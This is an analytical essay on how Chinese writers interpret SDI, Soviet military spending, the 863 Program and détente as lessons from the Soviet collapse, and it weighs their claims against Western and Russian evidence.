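Xu and Wang give the fullest Chinese account of SDI as a trap, in a specialist journal on Russia, Eastern Europe and Central Asia. Xu is an assistant research fellow at the Academy of Social Sciences' Institute of European Studies, and Wang holds the same rank at Shanghai International Studies University. Both posts are fairly junior, so the article carries little official weight. Unusually for Chinese writing on the collapse, they blame both a deliberate American plan and military spending.

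They call competitive strategy "a typical strategic trap" and divide it into four stages. The United States forces a competition on its rival, draws the rival towards fields where America is strong, builds a lead that the rival cannot match, and keeps up the pressure until the rival changes its behaviour. The field has to be important enough that the rival feels obliged to compete, but not so vital that it would rather fight. They add that the strategy fails if the rival ignores the contest or joins in selectively.

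They describe SDI as an illusion. In the early 1980s, most of the advanced military technology that worried Moscow was still immature. They argue that Washington therefore projected an image of superiority that it did not yet have, hoping to create what they call "adaptation anxiety" in the Soviet armed forces, so that they would spend heavily to close a partly imaginary gap. New American doctrines for conventional war had the same effect. Export restrictions then made each Soviet attempt to catch up slower and more expensive, because industry had to develop its own machine tools and microelectronics when it could no longer buy them. The resulting "competition black hole" consumed the country's resources.

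Xu and Wang are less sure of this than they sound. They begin by rejecting Western triumphalism, and say that without reliable data on Soviet military spending and GDP, nobody can fully assess what the strategy contributed to the collapse. They reject the claim that Reagan miraculously dragged down (*tuokua*) the Soviet Union, but in their conclusion they use the same verb to say that he did. They know the objections to Schweizer but take some of their most useful details from him, including the Soviet military's supposedly hysterical demand for new weapons after 1983 and an estimate that blocked technology exports cost Moscow $0.5–1 billion a year.

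They credit Ruan Jianping with the first Chinese article on imposing costs on a rival, published in 2017, nine years after two American analysts proposed doing this to China. They also complain that Chinese research on the subject relies mainly on foreign literature and tends to be more translation than analysis. This version of the Soviet lesson thus comes largely from American strategists, who described what they had done to Moscow, or believed they had done, while recommending it for use against Beijing. It owes little to Soviet archives or to the Party's studies. A Chinese reader can reasonably take the recommendation as evidence of American intentions, whether or not the history is accurate.

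Chinese reactions to Golden Dome, the missile shield for the American homeland that Trump ordered in January 2025, are a good test of how far the idea has spread. The shield resembles SDI more closely than anything since. Van Oudenaren (2025), in *China’s Responses to the U.S. “Golden Dome” Missile Defense Initiative*, surveys official statements, state media and experts. Sun Xiaobo, head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, told a meeting on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that the shield would gravely undermine strategic stability. Mao Ning, a spokesperson for the ministry, objected to weapons in space. Zhang Xiaogang of the defence ministry accused the United States of provoking an arms race in space and compared the project to opening Pandora's box. A joint statement with Russia on 8 May went further and accused Washington of deliberately acquiring the ability to strike first,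 as Liang (2025) reports in *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique*.

Nobody in the survey calls Golden Dome a plot to make China overspend. Official speakers treat an arms race as a danger to everyone's security. Their silence about such a plot is weak evidence about private fears, since a government afraid of being outspent would be unlikely to say so. But commentators with more freedom don't mention one either, and several think it is the United States that cannot afford an arms race. A cartoon on the Chinese military's website shows a cash-strapped United States forcing allies to pay for a revived Star Wars.

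Liu and Xie (2025), in *America's "Golden Dome"*, a column for the state news agency Xinhua, treat Star Wars as a failure that Washington has refused to learn from. Liu Chong directs a centre for science, technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state-affiliated think tank, where Xie Hao is an assistant research fellow. Xinhua notes that the views are their own. They contrast Golden Dome's official price of $175 billion with an estimate of $500 billion, which they attribute to the Congressional Budget Office, and repeat an American critic's description of the project as "a huge black hole". They predict that other countries will respond by building more offensive weapons and that the United States will struggle to pay for the resulting race.

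In terms of the formula, Liu and Xie are counting on a very low cost-exchange ratio. An article on the state-run site China.com, which Van Oudenaren summarises, cites a finding that would support them. The American Physical Society found that stopping ten solid-fuelled intercontinental missiles would take 16,000 interceptors. Even if one missile cost as much as 100 interceptors, China could offset such a defence for about 6% of its price. The article also quotes a former Pentagon space official who is far more optimistic about the technology, so the ratio is open to dispute. But a government that accepted the Physical Society's figure would have little reason to fear that competing with missile defence would exhaust it.

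### What the Soviet answer to SDI cost

The dispute over SDI went on for years with little evidence from the Soviet side. Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* criticized the literature for relying almost exclusively on American sources. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, supplied much of the missing evidence. His *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* draws on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who from 1974 to 1990 was a senior adviser to the Central Committee secretary in charge of the defence industry.

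Moscow at first chose something like the costly response. In July 1985 the leadership approved two large research programmes, D-20 for ground-based missile defence and SK-1000 for weapons in space. They were to provide the technology by 1995 in case the Soviet Union needed a layered missile defence, with no commitment to deploy anything. On paper the package rivalled SDI in scale, but much of it was older work under a new label. The government had approved the new Moscow missile defence system in 1978, and Skif, a space-based laser weapon, dated from 1976. SK-1000 also included the Mir space station and the Buran shuttle. Podvig suspects that the industry bundled these projects to secure their funding.

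Most of the new work stayed on paper. Skif was one of the more advanced projects, and its history is typical. Engineers rushed to build a mock-up of the spacecraft, but in February 1987 officials cancelled the experiments that might have looked like weapons tests, because these would have embarrassed Soviet arms negotiators. The mock-up flew that May and failed to reach orbit because of a software error. All work on its successor had stopped by September.

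By then the Soviet military had found a cheaper response to SDI. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov had concluded that even prototypes of laser and particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000, so the Soviets had time to respond. In the summer of 1987 the leadership approved two programmes of countermeasures, most of which used proven technology. One, Protivodeystviye ("counteraction"), would help Soviet missiles get through a shield. Its engineers studied engines with shorter burn times, missiles that rotate so that a laser cannot keep heating one spot, better decoys, and missiles with up to ten second stages, which would give the defence many more targets early in the flight. The other programme, Kontseptsiya-R, would attack SDI's satellites. Soviet officials estimated its cost at about 5% of D-20's and less than 1% of SK-1000's.

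Those percentages compare Soviet programmes with one another, so they are not cost-exchange ratios, and the shuttle and the space station inflate the SK-1000 total. But they show how wide a choice Moscow had. It didn't even deploy the missile countermeasures, because they were a contingency plan in case arms talks failed or the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty.

Podvig finds no evidence that SDI or the Soviet response to it added substantially to the military burden. He considers Soviet cost data too unreliable to settle the question, so he judges the scale of a programme by what engineers tested and the armed forces deployed. Large hidden spending is still possible, but it would have had to produce almost no hardware. The timing also counts against the exhaustion argument, because moving resources from the military to the civilian economy became prominent in internal discussions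 only around 1988, after the leadership had made its main decisions about SDI.

The same papers show that Soviet weapons designers wanted the expensive response and welcomed SDI as a chance to advance their own projects, while political leaders doubted that they could hold the industry back. So if there was a trap, the Soviet defence industry did more than American deception to push the country into it. Xu and Wang concentrate on what Washington made Soviet leaders believe, and almost entirely miss the industry's role.

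### How heavy the burden was

Podvig agrees that military spending as a whole weighed heavily on the Soviet economy, but nobody can say exactly how heavily. The National Interest reports the American estimates in the table, and Xu and Wang give their own range.

| Who made the estimate | Military share of the Soviet economy |
|---|---|
| US intelligence until 1975 | 6% |
| CIA, revised figure | 12% |
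| Defense Intelligence Agency, at the time of the revision | close to 30% |
| The National Interest, looking back | 33% to 40% |
| Xu and Wang, for the 1980s | 15% to 25% |

Part of the disagreement is about what the armed forces cost. Planners set Soviet prices, so the rouble price of a tank did not show what the economy gave up to build it. Podvig warns that even the official figures published after the collapse may not be comparable between programmes or periods. The rest of the disagreement is about the size of the economy. Armed forces that cost 6 units take up 12% of an economy of 50, but 36% of an economy of 16.7. Much of the gap between the CIA's revised figure and the highest estimates could therefore come from lower estimates of Soviet output.

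Xu and Wang's figures for industry show how carelessly writers can repeat such numbers. They say that the military-industrial complex took up two-thirds of Soviet industrial capacity, and later that the military absorbed about 40% of industrial production and 70% of the capacity of enterprises. The source they cite for the last two figures is a RAND study of the trade performance of American industries.

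American intelligence did not understand the subject well either. The Strategist's *The China threat and lessons from the collapse of the Soviet Union* (2021) recalls that the Soviet state was secretive, its statistics were untrustworthy and people ridiculed any balanced assessment. As late as 1986 Robert Gates, then deputy director of the CIA, told the article's author that the Soviet Union was about to overtake the United States in military power. Some of Reagan's advisers did expect the Soviet system to implode, but the administration as a whole was not confident that a plan to bring this about was working.

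Soviet military spending may well have risen after 1983. An article in The National Interest claims that it grew by nearly 50% in the five years before Gorbachev took office and by another 45% under him, which would have more than doubled the budget in about a decade. These increases are hard to reconcile with the article's other numbers. It says that military spending eventually reached 39% of GDP. If the economy grew only a little, the share at the start of the decade would have been around 20%, well below the 30% figure that the Defense Intelligence Agency was already arguing for in the 1970s.

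Even if spending did rise, SDI did not necessarily cause it. Some of the claimed rise came before Reagan's speech, and Podvig describes a missile modernisation cycle that began around 1983 and could not incorporate new countermeasures until the next generation of weapons in the mid-1990s. Most of the money spent on missiles in those years went on what Soviet planners had already decided to buy.

### The case for a slower exhaustion

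A more careful version of the exhaustion argument does not depend on SDI. A state that insists on military parity with a rival twice its size must spend twice the rival's share of GDP every year, even if the rival never tries to trick it into spending more. Over decades this does far more damage than any single programme. Suppose that parity costs the smaller economy an extra 10% of GDP, that half of this would otherwise have gone into investment, and that every 5 units of investment add 1 unit to annual output. Growth is then one percentage point lower, and after 20 years the economy is about 18% smaller than it would have been. On the same assumptions, five years of offsetting a new American programme at 0.6% of GDP leaves it about 0.3% smaller. These numbers are only illustrative, and the true loss may have been lower because the Soviet Union used investment badly. But the gap between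 the two cases is large enough that the argument holds even if the assumptions are well off.

Respectable evidence also supports this version. Podvig reports that the Soviet leadership was extremely concerned about the military burden, although he finds no sign that SDI added much to it. Xu and Wang point out that the armed forces were the only customer for military technology and kept it secret, so Soviet advances in electronics did almost nothing for civilian industry. The Chinese historians in Zuo's review had made a similar case about militarisation and living standards. The Western political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth have made economic constraints central to explaining the end of the Cold War, in a series of articles that Trachtenberg cites in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*.

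The long burden of the arms race can explain why Gorbachev wanted arms cuts and economic reform, but it explains the state's collapse less well. In *Collapse* (2021), the historian Vladislav Zubok attributes much of the collapse to Gorbachev's leadership, character and beliefs. According to The Strategist's summary of the book, his policy of openness helped anti-communist and nationalist movements grow, and he gave away power on an unprecedented scale, which eroded the Party's legitimacy. In The Strategist's view, another leader could have kept the Soviet system going for decades, much as North Korea's rulers have done with theirs. North Korea is hard to reconcile with any version of the argument that military spending exhausted the Soviet Union, because it has survived despite being far poorer than the Soviet Union was and spending heavily on its military.

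The remaining disagreement is about what would have happened if a Soviet leader had kept censorship and the Party's monopoly of power. Those who stress the burden of military spending can argue that this would only have postponed the crisis, since the economy would have kept falling behind. But a delay of several decades would have given Moscow the chance to give up military parity and spend less, which it never seriously tried before the late 1980s.

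## How China responded to SDI and to the Soviet example

China began shrinking its armed forces several years before Moscow did. In April 1985 Hu Yaobang, then the Party's general secretary, announced on a visit to New Zealand that China would cut a million soldiers from its army during 1985 and 1986. Deng Xiaoping, who held the real power, had called for the cut the previous November so that more money could go to the civilian economy. The Soviet collapse was still six years away, so it could not have influenced the decision. But Deng was willing to spend on new technology, and in March 1986 he approved a large state research programme, partly in response to SDI.

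### Why Beijing opposed SDI

Deng objected to SDI in private as well as in public. According to the British *Record of a Meeting Between the Prime Minister and Chairman Deng Xiaoping* (1984), he asked Margaret Thatcher that December to persuade Reagan not to develop weapons in space, because they would escalate the arms race. He added that China understood the American aim of forcing Soviet concessions on nuclear missiles, but he did not describe SDI to Thatcher as an attempt to ruin the Soviet economy. According to a Xinhua dispatch in JPRS's *Worldwide Report Arms Control* (1985), part of a US government series of foreign press reports, he told the Bavarian leader Franz-Josef Strauss in October 1985 that China opposed space weapons whichever superpower developed them.

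Chinese specialists worried most about how the Soviet Union would respond to SDI. Holmes (1986), in *U.S.-Soviet-China Relations and Strategic Defense*, summarises their views, relying largely on a study by Bonnie Glaser and Banning Garrett. Holmes worked for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative Washington think tank, and argued in favour of SDI. By his count, China had 140 to 150 nuclear missiles, only six of which could reach every part of the Soviet Union. If SDI led Moscow to expand its own missile defences, they might stop the few Chinese missiles that survived a first strike. A minority, mainly military analysts, thought SDI was defensive and might even be stabilising.

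*Views of Chinese Military and Civilian Analysts on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (2023), an online archive's summary of a Cold War report, says that Chinese analysts thought they had 20 to 30 years to develop countermeasures to SDI. They also saw some benefits, because SDI had brought the Soviet Union back to arms talks and Moscow's wish to stop it gave Beijing more room to manoeuvre between the superpowers.

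Technology was a more immediate concern. Lasers, sensors and interceptors developed for missile defence could also transform conventional war, and some Chinese feared that this would wipe out their army's recent gains on the Soviet border. Many officials argued that, at best, China would face an expensive conventional arms race with the Soviet Union, which could take funds from economic modernisation. This argument, current in China five years before the Soviet collapse, is close to the exhaustion argument. But these officials saw Moscow as the rival in the race, and they were describing a side effect of American research, not an American plot against China.

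The same analysts feared the expense of competing, but they also feared missing the technology altogether, and thought China might join European research projects. Beijing responded by leaving its nuclear force much as it was and spending on research. Zhao (2024) points out in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* that China did not significantly expand its nuclear capabilities after 1983, or after the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

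### The letter of March 1986

On 3 March 1986 four senior scientists sent Deng a proposal that China keep up with the world's strategic technologies. Wang Daheng, an optics specialist, drafted it. The other signatories were Wang Ganchang, a nuclear physicist, Chen Fangyun, an expert in radio electronics, and Yang Jiachi, who worked on spacecraft and automatic control. ChinaTalk's *China's Robotics Dream Began in 1972* recounts that the four bypassed official channels and had Deng's son-in-law, who worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, deliver the proposal by hand.

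According to *863计划* (Liu 2019), a history of the programme in the Shanghai magazine Xinmin Weekly, they argued that high technology was a contest of national power and that China could not stand aside from it. They said that money could not buy the technologies that really mattered, and that a country that started late was choosing to fall behind and would find it hard to recover. They also said China should put its experienced specialists to work while they could still train successors. Two days later Deng wrote on the letter that the matter needed a quick decision. The 863 Program takes its name from the year and month of these events.

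SDI was one of several foreign programmes that worried the scientists. Liu lists it with Eureka, a European research programme, and a Japanese ten-year plan for science and technology. *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)*, a short official history by China's Ministry of Science and Technology, does not mention SDI and refers only to a worldwide technological revolution and competition. The programme's founders concluded from SDI that the leading powers were investing in a whole range of new technologies at once, so it would be wrong to call the programme China's version of Star Wars.

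More than 200 scientists then spent over half a year reviewing the proposal, as Du Xiangwan (2019), a nuclear weapons physicist who later led the programme's laser group, recalls. They settled on limited goals and on combining military and civilian work, with civilian work first. The Party and government issued the plan on 18 November 1986. It covered 15 themes in seven fields:

- biotechnology;
- space;
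- information technology;
- advanced defence technology;
- automation;
- energy;
- new materials.

Biotechnology came first on the list, which surprised even biologists, but the programme also had a military side. Du's group worked on high-energy lasers, one of the technologies SDI depended on, and continued after sceptics questioned whether it should. China criticised SDI while working to understand some of the same physics.

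The funding was generous by the scientists' standards. When officials asked Wang Ganchang how much the work would need, he hesitated for a long time and then suggested 200 million yuan a year. According to Liu's article, Deng and the leadership approved 10 billion yuan over 15 years, more than three times what Wang had asked for. ChinaTalk puts the total at 5% of one year's government spending, so the annual cost was about a third of 1%. Actual spending may have been lower. CERNET (2001), China's education and research network, quotes a science ministry official as saying that 5.7 billion yuan had gone into the programme by then.

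The budget was small by American standards. At the 1986 exchange rate, 10 billion yuan was a little under $3 billion, while Holmes reports that the Reagan administration requested $4.8 billion for SDI in the 1987 financial year alone. China was not trying to match or defeat SDI, so these figures don't indicate what a Chinese counter to missile defence would have cost. But Beijing did limit the expense of keeping up. Chinese scientists had a large say in which fields to pursue, whereas the defence industry had largely shaped the Soviet research packages of 1985. Most of the fields China chose had civilian uses, and the aim was to narrow a gap, not to reach parity.

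### AI within the programme

The 863 Program paid for both intelligent computing and robotics. The best contemporary evidence is a special page on the programme in China's *Science and Technology Daily* of 25 March 1990, translated in JPRS's *Science & Technology China* (1990). Jiang Xinsong, who headed the automation field, names its two main topics there as intelligent robotics and computer-integrated manufacturing, which links a factory's design, planning and machinery through shared data. He writes that automation depends on three technologies, which are AI, sensors and system integration. By 2000 his field was supposed to produce precise assembly robots, underwater robots that worked without a cable, and mobile robots for dangerous places. The page also carried an article on AI by Zhang Bo. Intelligent computer systems were a project in the information field, and this division kept robotics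 apart from computing for years.

China's alarm about foreign technology programmes in the 1980s, including SDI, led directly to some of its early state funding for AI, but Chinese interest in AI predated SDI. ChinaTalk traces Jiang's campaign to 1972, when he and two colleagues drafted a petition asking Beijing to invest in AI and robotics. The petition failed. Some of the people they approached thought robots were science fiction, and radicals later attacked AI as "idealist pseudoscience". By 1978 the national science plan described computers that could take over some kinds of mental work, and in 1979 Jiang attended an AI conference in Tokyo.

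Japan probably influenced the content of this research more than the United States did. Jiang admired how the Japanese divided robotics work between universities, government and companies. In 1985 Chinese researchers held a national seminar on "fifth-generation computers", the name of a Japanese project to build machines that could reason. The alarm of 1986 brought money and political protection to a field that already had advocates. Jiang's generation wanted factory machines that could plan and recognise objects, and had no notion of AI systems like today's, trained on most of the world's text.

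Later events seemed to confirm the letter's warning that China could not buy the technology that mattered most. A car plant in Shenyang relied on American automated vehicles to move parts until the United States tightened export controls in 1991 and cut off sales. The plant turned to Jiang's institute, which delivered a Chinese-built vehicle in 1993. Engineers with that experience had reason to think that China needed to develop such technology itself, even if it stayed out of an arms race.

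### Pledges and budgets

Chinese governments have promised restraint for decades. The Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* notes that low military spending and troop cuts were themes of China's earlier white papers on arms control. In the latest white paper, from November 2025, the State Council Information Office says that China "never engages in any form of arms race" and rules out a nuclear arms race with any country, whether in spending, numbers or scale.

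It is hard to say what would break the white paper's pledge to keep nuclear forces at the minimum that national security requires, because that minimum rises whenever an opponent improves its defences or its ability to strike first. The improvements the paper lists include one in "missile penetration", the ability to get past missile defences. China can therefore take part in an arms race while sincerely believing that it is only maintaining a minimum. Any account of Chinese restraint must also fit with the recent rapid growth of China's nuclear arsenal. Zhao notes that China built three large fields of missile silos at the same time as part of this growth.

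The 2025 white paper calls defence spending "relatively low" as a share of GDP but does not give the share. The 2019 defence white paper put it at 5.43% in 1979 and 1.26% in 2017. Outside estimates are higher, because the official budget leaves out items such as some military research and paramilitary police. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent Swedish body, estimated Chinese military spending in 2024 at $314 billion, or 1.7% of GDP. The Pentagon estimated that China spent 40% to 90% more that year than it announced, which would be roughly 1.7% to 2.4% of GDP.

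| Country and period | Military share of GDP | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| China, 1979 | 5.4% | Chinese government |
| China, 2017 | 1.3% | Chinese government |
| China, 2024 | 1.7% | SIPRI |
| China, 2024 | 1.7% to 2.4% | Calculated from the Pentagon's estimate |
| United States, mid-1980s | About 6% | US budget figures |
| United States, 2024 | 3.4% | SIPRI |
| Soviet Union, 1970s and 1980s | 12% to 40% | CIA's revised figure to the highest American estimate |

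Even the top of the Pentagon's range is only a fifth of the CIA's figure for the Soviet Union. Some analysts convert Chinese spending to dollars using local prices, to show how much a yuan buys in China, and this makes the military budget look much larger. But the same conversion also makes the economy look larger, so it changes the military's share of it much less.

China's defence spending fell to a low share of GDP before the Soviet Union dissolved, which makes the low share hard to attribute to lessons from the collapse. According to the 2019 white paper, the share had been below 2% for three decades, so it reached that range by about 1989. Deng had cut it to pay for economic reform. The Soviet example may have helped to keep it low afterwards, when the army wanted more and the country could afford it, but the published figures cannot show that.

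### The charge that Beijing is repeating Soviet mistakes

Minxin Pei, a political scientist in the United States, thinks Chinese leaders learned only part of the lesson. In The Japan Times in September 2018, he credited them with understanding that the Party's legitimacy depends on economic growth, but he saw them at risk of repeating two other Soviet blunders. One was "a costly and unwinnable arms race" with the United States. The other was imperial overreach, in which Moscow had spent heavily on badly run client regimes of little strategic value. In a version of the article published by the German Marshall Fund, he describes China as paying a lot for a few friends and getting little in return.

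Much of the reply to the first charge is in Pei's own figures. He reports that Chinese income per head rose from $333 in 1991 to $7,329 in 2017, a 22-fold increase. With that growth, a government could have increased military spending per person 22-fold without taking a larger share of people's income.

An economy that grows by 8% a year is 4.7 times as large after 20 years. If the military always gets 1.5% of GDP, its budget grows by the same factor. In an economy growing by only 2% a year, the same budget increase would raise the military's share from 1.5% to 4.7% of GDP. The Soviet Union was much closer to the slow-growing case, and it started from a far higher share. A rapid rise in Chinese military spending is therefore good evidence of growing military power, but not of economic strain.

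This advantage shrinks as growth slows. In the mid-2020s China's official defence budget has risen by about 7% a year and the economy, before adjusting for inflation, by about 4%. If both rates continued, defence spending that starts at 1.7% of GDP would reach 2.3% after ten years and 3% after twenty. It would take almost 70 years to reach the 12% that the CIA estimated for the Soviet Union.

Pei's warning would look stronger if the United States rearmed on the scale of the 1980s. If Washington went back to spending 6% of GDP on its military and Beijing matched every extra dollar, China's military spending would rise to nearly 6% of its GDP, because its economy was about 64% as large as America's in 2024 at market exchange rates. That would hurt a country with an ageing population and slowing growth. But as a share of GDP, it would be only slightly more than China spent in 1979 and half of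 what the CIA estimated the Soviet Union spent.

China's military build-up is sustainable on current figures. Pei could still be right that the arms race is unwinnable, since a country can afford to compete for decades without ever getting ahead. His complaint about the cost of supporting friendly governments also stands, because the defence budget does not include loans and aid to them.

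## What Chinese writers concluded from détente

Détente appealed in the 1970s partly because it promised to save money. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, points out that both superpowers wanted relief from rapidly rising military spending, and that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to want such relief now. Chinese writers therefore judge détente mainly on other grounds. Some believe that easing tension exposed the Soviet system to Western influence and helped to destroy it. Others believe détente showed how two enemies can avoid a war. Chinese leaders at the time, by contrast, thought détente was making the Soviet Union stronger.

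### Beijing's campaign against détente

In August 1975, 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act, the high point of détente in Europe. On 20 October (date from the Ford Presidential Library's *Secretary Kissinger's Visit to China*, 1975), Deng Xiaoping, then a vice premier, told Henry Kissinger that the West was repeating the mistakes of the 1930s. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Deng called the Helsinki meeting the "European Insecurity Conference" and compared it to Munich, where Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938. He said the two countries had hoped to turn Hitler east against the Soviet Union, but Hitler attacked the West first.

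Deng also thought the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States and Europe combined in military strength but had two weaknesses, a shortage of grain and backward industrial technology. He did not understand why the West was using its own strengths to make up for them. He did not think treaties would restrain Moscow, which in his view had speeded up its nuclear programme after the agreements of 1972. He thought they would only demoralise people in the West and make them less willing to prepare for war.

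Kissinger replied that if Beijing really believed Washington was pushing the Soviet Union to attack in the East, cooperation between China and the United States was in danger. He added that those in the East who had tried to turn Hitler westwards had become his victims too.

The German periodical China aktuell (1975) reported that Edward Heath, a former British prime minister, said after returning from Beijing in autumn 1975 that "Munich" had come up often when he and Mao Zedong discussed Helsinki. The official magazine Peking Review (1976) ridiculed Soviet peace proposals at the United Nations, noting that Moscow had introduced one of them the year after it invaded Czechoslovakia.

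Chinese leaders' private and public statements agree, so they probably meant what they said. But they also had a motive to exaggerate, because China was safer if the United States treated Moscow as an enemy. Deng told Kissinger that a million Soviet troops stood on the border with China. American conservatives made a similar case without that motive. According to the think tank CEPA, Ronald Reagan, then out of office, said Helsinki gave an American "stamp of approval" to Soviet rule over Eastern Europe.

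Deng feared that détente would weaken the West's will to resist. Chinese writers who now call détente a danger mean that it weakened the will of Soviet communists.

### Helsinki and the infiltration argument

Moscow wanted the Helsinki Final Act because it acknowledged the borders of Eastern Europe. In return, every signatory accepted ten principles, and the seventh was respect for human rights. The Center for History and New Media's *Helsinki Accords* notes that each country also published the text at home.

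The infiltration argument begins with that publication. Soviet citizens could now hold their rulers to a signed promise. Trade, travel and broadcasting brought more of them into contact with Western life, and dissidents gained a legal argument and a foreign audience. Western ideas then spread upwards through the Party until Gorbachev adopted them as his "new thinking", which put the common interests of humanity above class struggle. When the crisis came, leaders who no longer believed in the system did not defend it. Xi Jinping was referring to this loss of nerve when he complained that nobody had been man enough to resist.

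Chinese writers who make this argument focus mostly on what Soviet leaders believed. Li Shenming, who made the Party's films about the collapse, traces the error to Khrushchev and Brezhnev, who he says misjudged the nature of imperialism and pursued "peaceful coexistence" out of wishful thinking. In his account, Gorbachev then accepted Western values as universal and "sold the core interests of the Soviet Union" to win the West's trust. Li warns that international politics always involves a struggle between infiltration and resistance to it. Hu puts more weight on information than Li does. In *The Symptoms, Damages, and Lessons of Historical Nihilism*, Hu repeats the charge of historical nihilism and also worries that new technologies are ending the one-way flow of information in China.

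Even Li does not tell China to avoid détente. He wants socialist states to steer international relations towards peace where they can, as long as they keep their principles. He blames the collapse first on the Soviet party's own decay, so in his account Western influence became dangerous only after the party's leaders had grown corrupt and out of touch.

Li's 2006 film counted Western trade and technical aid among the means of subverting the Soviet Union. Deng had objected to such trade because he thought it would rescue the Soviet economy. Both could be partly right, since imported grain might have kept the system going for a time while contact with the West weakened belief in it. But détente is hard to describe as an obvious trap, because the most suspicious observers of the time, in Beijing and in Washington, thought the West was being fooled.

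The best evidence that Helsinki mattered comes from outside China. Davy, a British writer on the Helsinki process, concludes that the Final Act stimulated dissent in the Soviet Union and its empire and contributed to the peaceful end of the Cold War. In *The Final Act* (2005), Anatoly Adamishin, Gorbachev's deputy foreign minister from 1986 to 1990, called the agreement a powerful catalyst for the changes that followed. The historian Yuliya von Saal, in *The Helsinki process and the disintegration of the Soviet Union* (2014), finds that it began to affect Soviet politics as soon as the leaders had signed it, but treats it as one of several causes. None of these accounts depends on the West having planned the result.

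### Does the timing fit?

The Soviet system was not in trouble by the late 1970s, as it should have been if contact with the West was enough to bring it down. In May 1976 a group of dissidents in Moscow began to monitor whether the government was keeping its Helsinki promises. The authorities jailed or exiled most of the group's members, and it disbanded in September 1982. By then détente was over and the Party was firmly in control.

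As Li's own chronology shows, the collapse followed decisions that Gorbachev made after 1985. Li writes that the 1989 elections brought dissidents into the Soviet parliament, and he calls the Party's decision to give up its constitutional monopoly on power in 1990 a fatal blow. The dissidents held much the same ideas as in the 1970s, but the government now let them stand for office.

Those who believe in infiltration can reasonably reply that ideas work slowly. Officials who read Western books or travelled in the 1970s were running the country ten years later. Relations with the West also improved again after 1985, so the collapse did coincide with a second period of détente. The timing therefore rules out the simple version, in which Helsinki produced a dissident movement that overthrew the state, but Western ideas may still have changed the minds of the people who chose to reform.

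Albania offers another test. It was the only European communist state that stayed out of the Helsinki process. It did so until 1990, according to *The Helsinki Process* (2024), a staff overview from the US government's Helsinki Commission, and its communist government still lost power soon afterwards. The test is imperfect, since Albania's rulers fell after those of its neighbours and probably because of them.

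China itself is the hardest case for the infiltration argument. In 1991 Party conservatives ran a campaign against peaceful evolution. An editor's introduction to Xu, in *1991年“反和平演变”的高层决策*, says the campaign quietly faded after Deng toured the south and revived economic reform. China then opened to far more Western trade, study and travel than the Soviet Union ever had, and the Party still rules. Li would answer that the Party survived because it kept control of ideology and the army. If so, contact with the West was not enough to bring down the Party, and the outcome depended on how the government handled that contact.

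Some Chinese specialists go further and reject the premise. At a Peking University symposium, senior experts on the Soviet Union agreed that the ruling party itself was the fundamental cause of the collapse. They listed a lack of respect for human rights and diverse ideas among its failings. On that view, the human rights principle in the Helsinki Final Act drew attention to a fault that the Soviet party should have corrected for its own sake.

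### The case for copying the superpowers

Other Chinese writers take a practical interest in détente and study its confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, advance notice of exercises and rules for ships that meet at sea. Interest in these measures extends beyond liberal academics. Ge, an officer in the People's Liberation Army, calls learning from them an effective way to improve China's security in *A Review of U.S.-USSR Confidence-Building Measures During the Cold War*, a 2016 article in *China Military Science*.

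Ge accepts part of the infiltration argument. He writes that President Kennedy's 1963 "Strategy of Peace" was meant to bring about peaceful evolution in the Soviet Union but still had a fairly positive effect. A Chinese officer can thus believe both that the United States used détente to subvert the Soviet Union and that the Soviet Union was right to take part. Ge objects to unequal bargains and criticises Gorbachev for conceding too much.

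Ge credits trade with helping to make the 1972 summit possible. In 1971, when plans for a summit had stalled, the United States signed contracts with Moscow worth $136 million for grain and $125 million for mining and drilling equipment. Ge recommends cooperation in easier fields as a way into military talks.

Chinese authors' favourite agreement seems to be the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the American and Soviet navies signed in May 1972. Yu (2022) tells its history in *US-Soviet Top-Down Trust-Building*. In the late 1960s the two navies had hundreds of dangerous encounters, including close manoeuvres and simulated attacks. Washington proposed talks in 1967, but Moscow ignored the proposal for more than two years before making its own offer in 1971. It then sent some of its most senior naval officers to negotiate. The agreement substantially reduced incidents and outlasted both détente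 and the Soviet Union.

Yu, a professor at Peking University, thinks the US-Soviet naval agreement is a good example for China but doubts that it would be easy to repeat, because the two navies had a narrow, concrete problem and capable negotiators at a time when relations were improving. He also sees the Soviet collapse in 1991 as an obstacle, because it left China with a negative view of how Moscow dealt with the United States, and China's leaders are likely to treat some Cold War agreements as mistakes to avoid.

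Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel who once ran the defence ministry's centre for security cooperation, has argued most persistently among Chinese writers for copying the superpowers. In *US and China should learn from the Cold War*, Zhou (2021) writes that the Cold War did not turn hot partly because of professional contact between the superpowers' militaries and a growing list of agreements, and not through luck alone. He concludes, "The longer the list, the smaller the risk of war."

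Zhou does not think the Soviet model fits neatly. Washington and Moscow had recognised spheres of influence that kept their forces apart, while American and Chinese ships meet regularly in waters close to China. The superpowers were also deterred by roughly equal nuclear arsenals. He thinks both differences make an accident today harder to manage, which is a reason to want more rules. A former Pentagon official who had managed relations with the Chinese military was sceptical when Zhou later proposed an agreement on the US–Soviet model, according to the South China Morning Post's *Would a Cold War-style agreement help prevent China-US tensions from escalating?*

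In *Trust but Talk* (2025), Zhou adapts Reagan's slogan "trust but verify". The superpowers had to verify because they were limiting huge arsenals. China and the United States are not doing that, so he wants them to start by talking regularly, which does not require trust. Liu Chong, the think-tank researcher who dismissed Golden Dome as a repeat of Star Wars, makes a similar argument in Sinification's *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*. He reasons that if Moscow and Washington could build a shared framework for analysing the risks, Beijing and Washington should be able to do so too.

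### Why Beijing resists guardrails

American officials, particularly under President Joe Biden, used the word "guardrails" for rules and channels that would stop competition from turning into war. Beijing disliked the term, and in March 2023 Qin Gang, then China's foreign minister, said that if the United States kept speeding down the wrong path, "no amount of guardrails can prevent derailing". The two governments disagreed about whether the danger came from accidents or from American policy.

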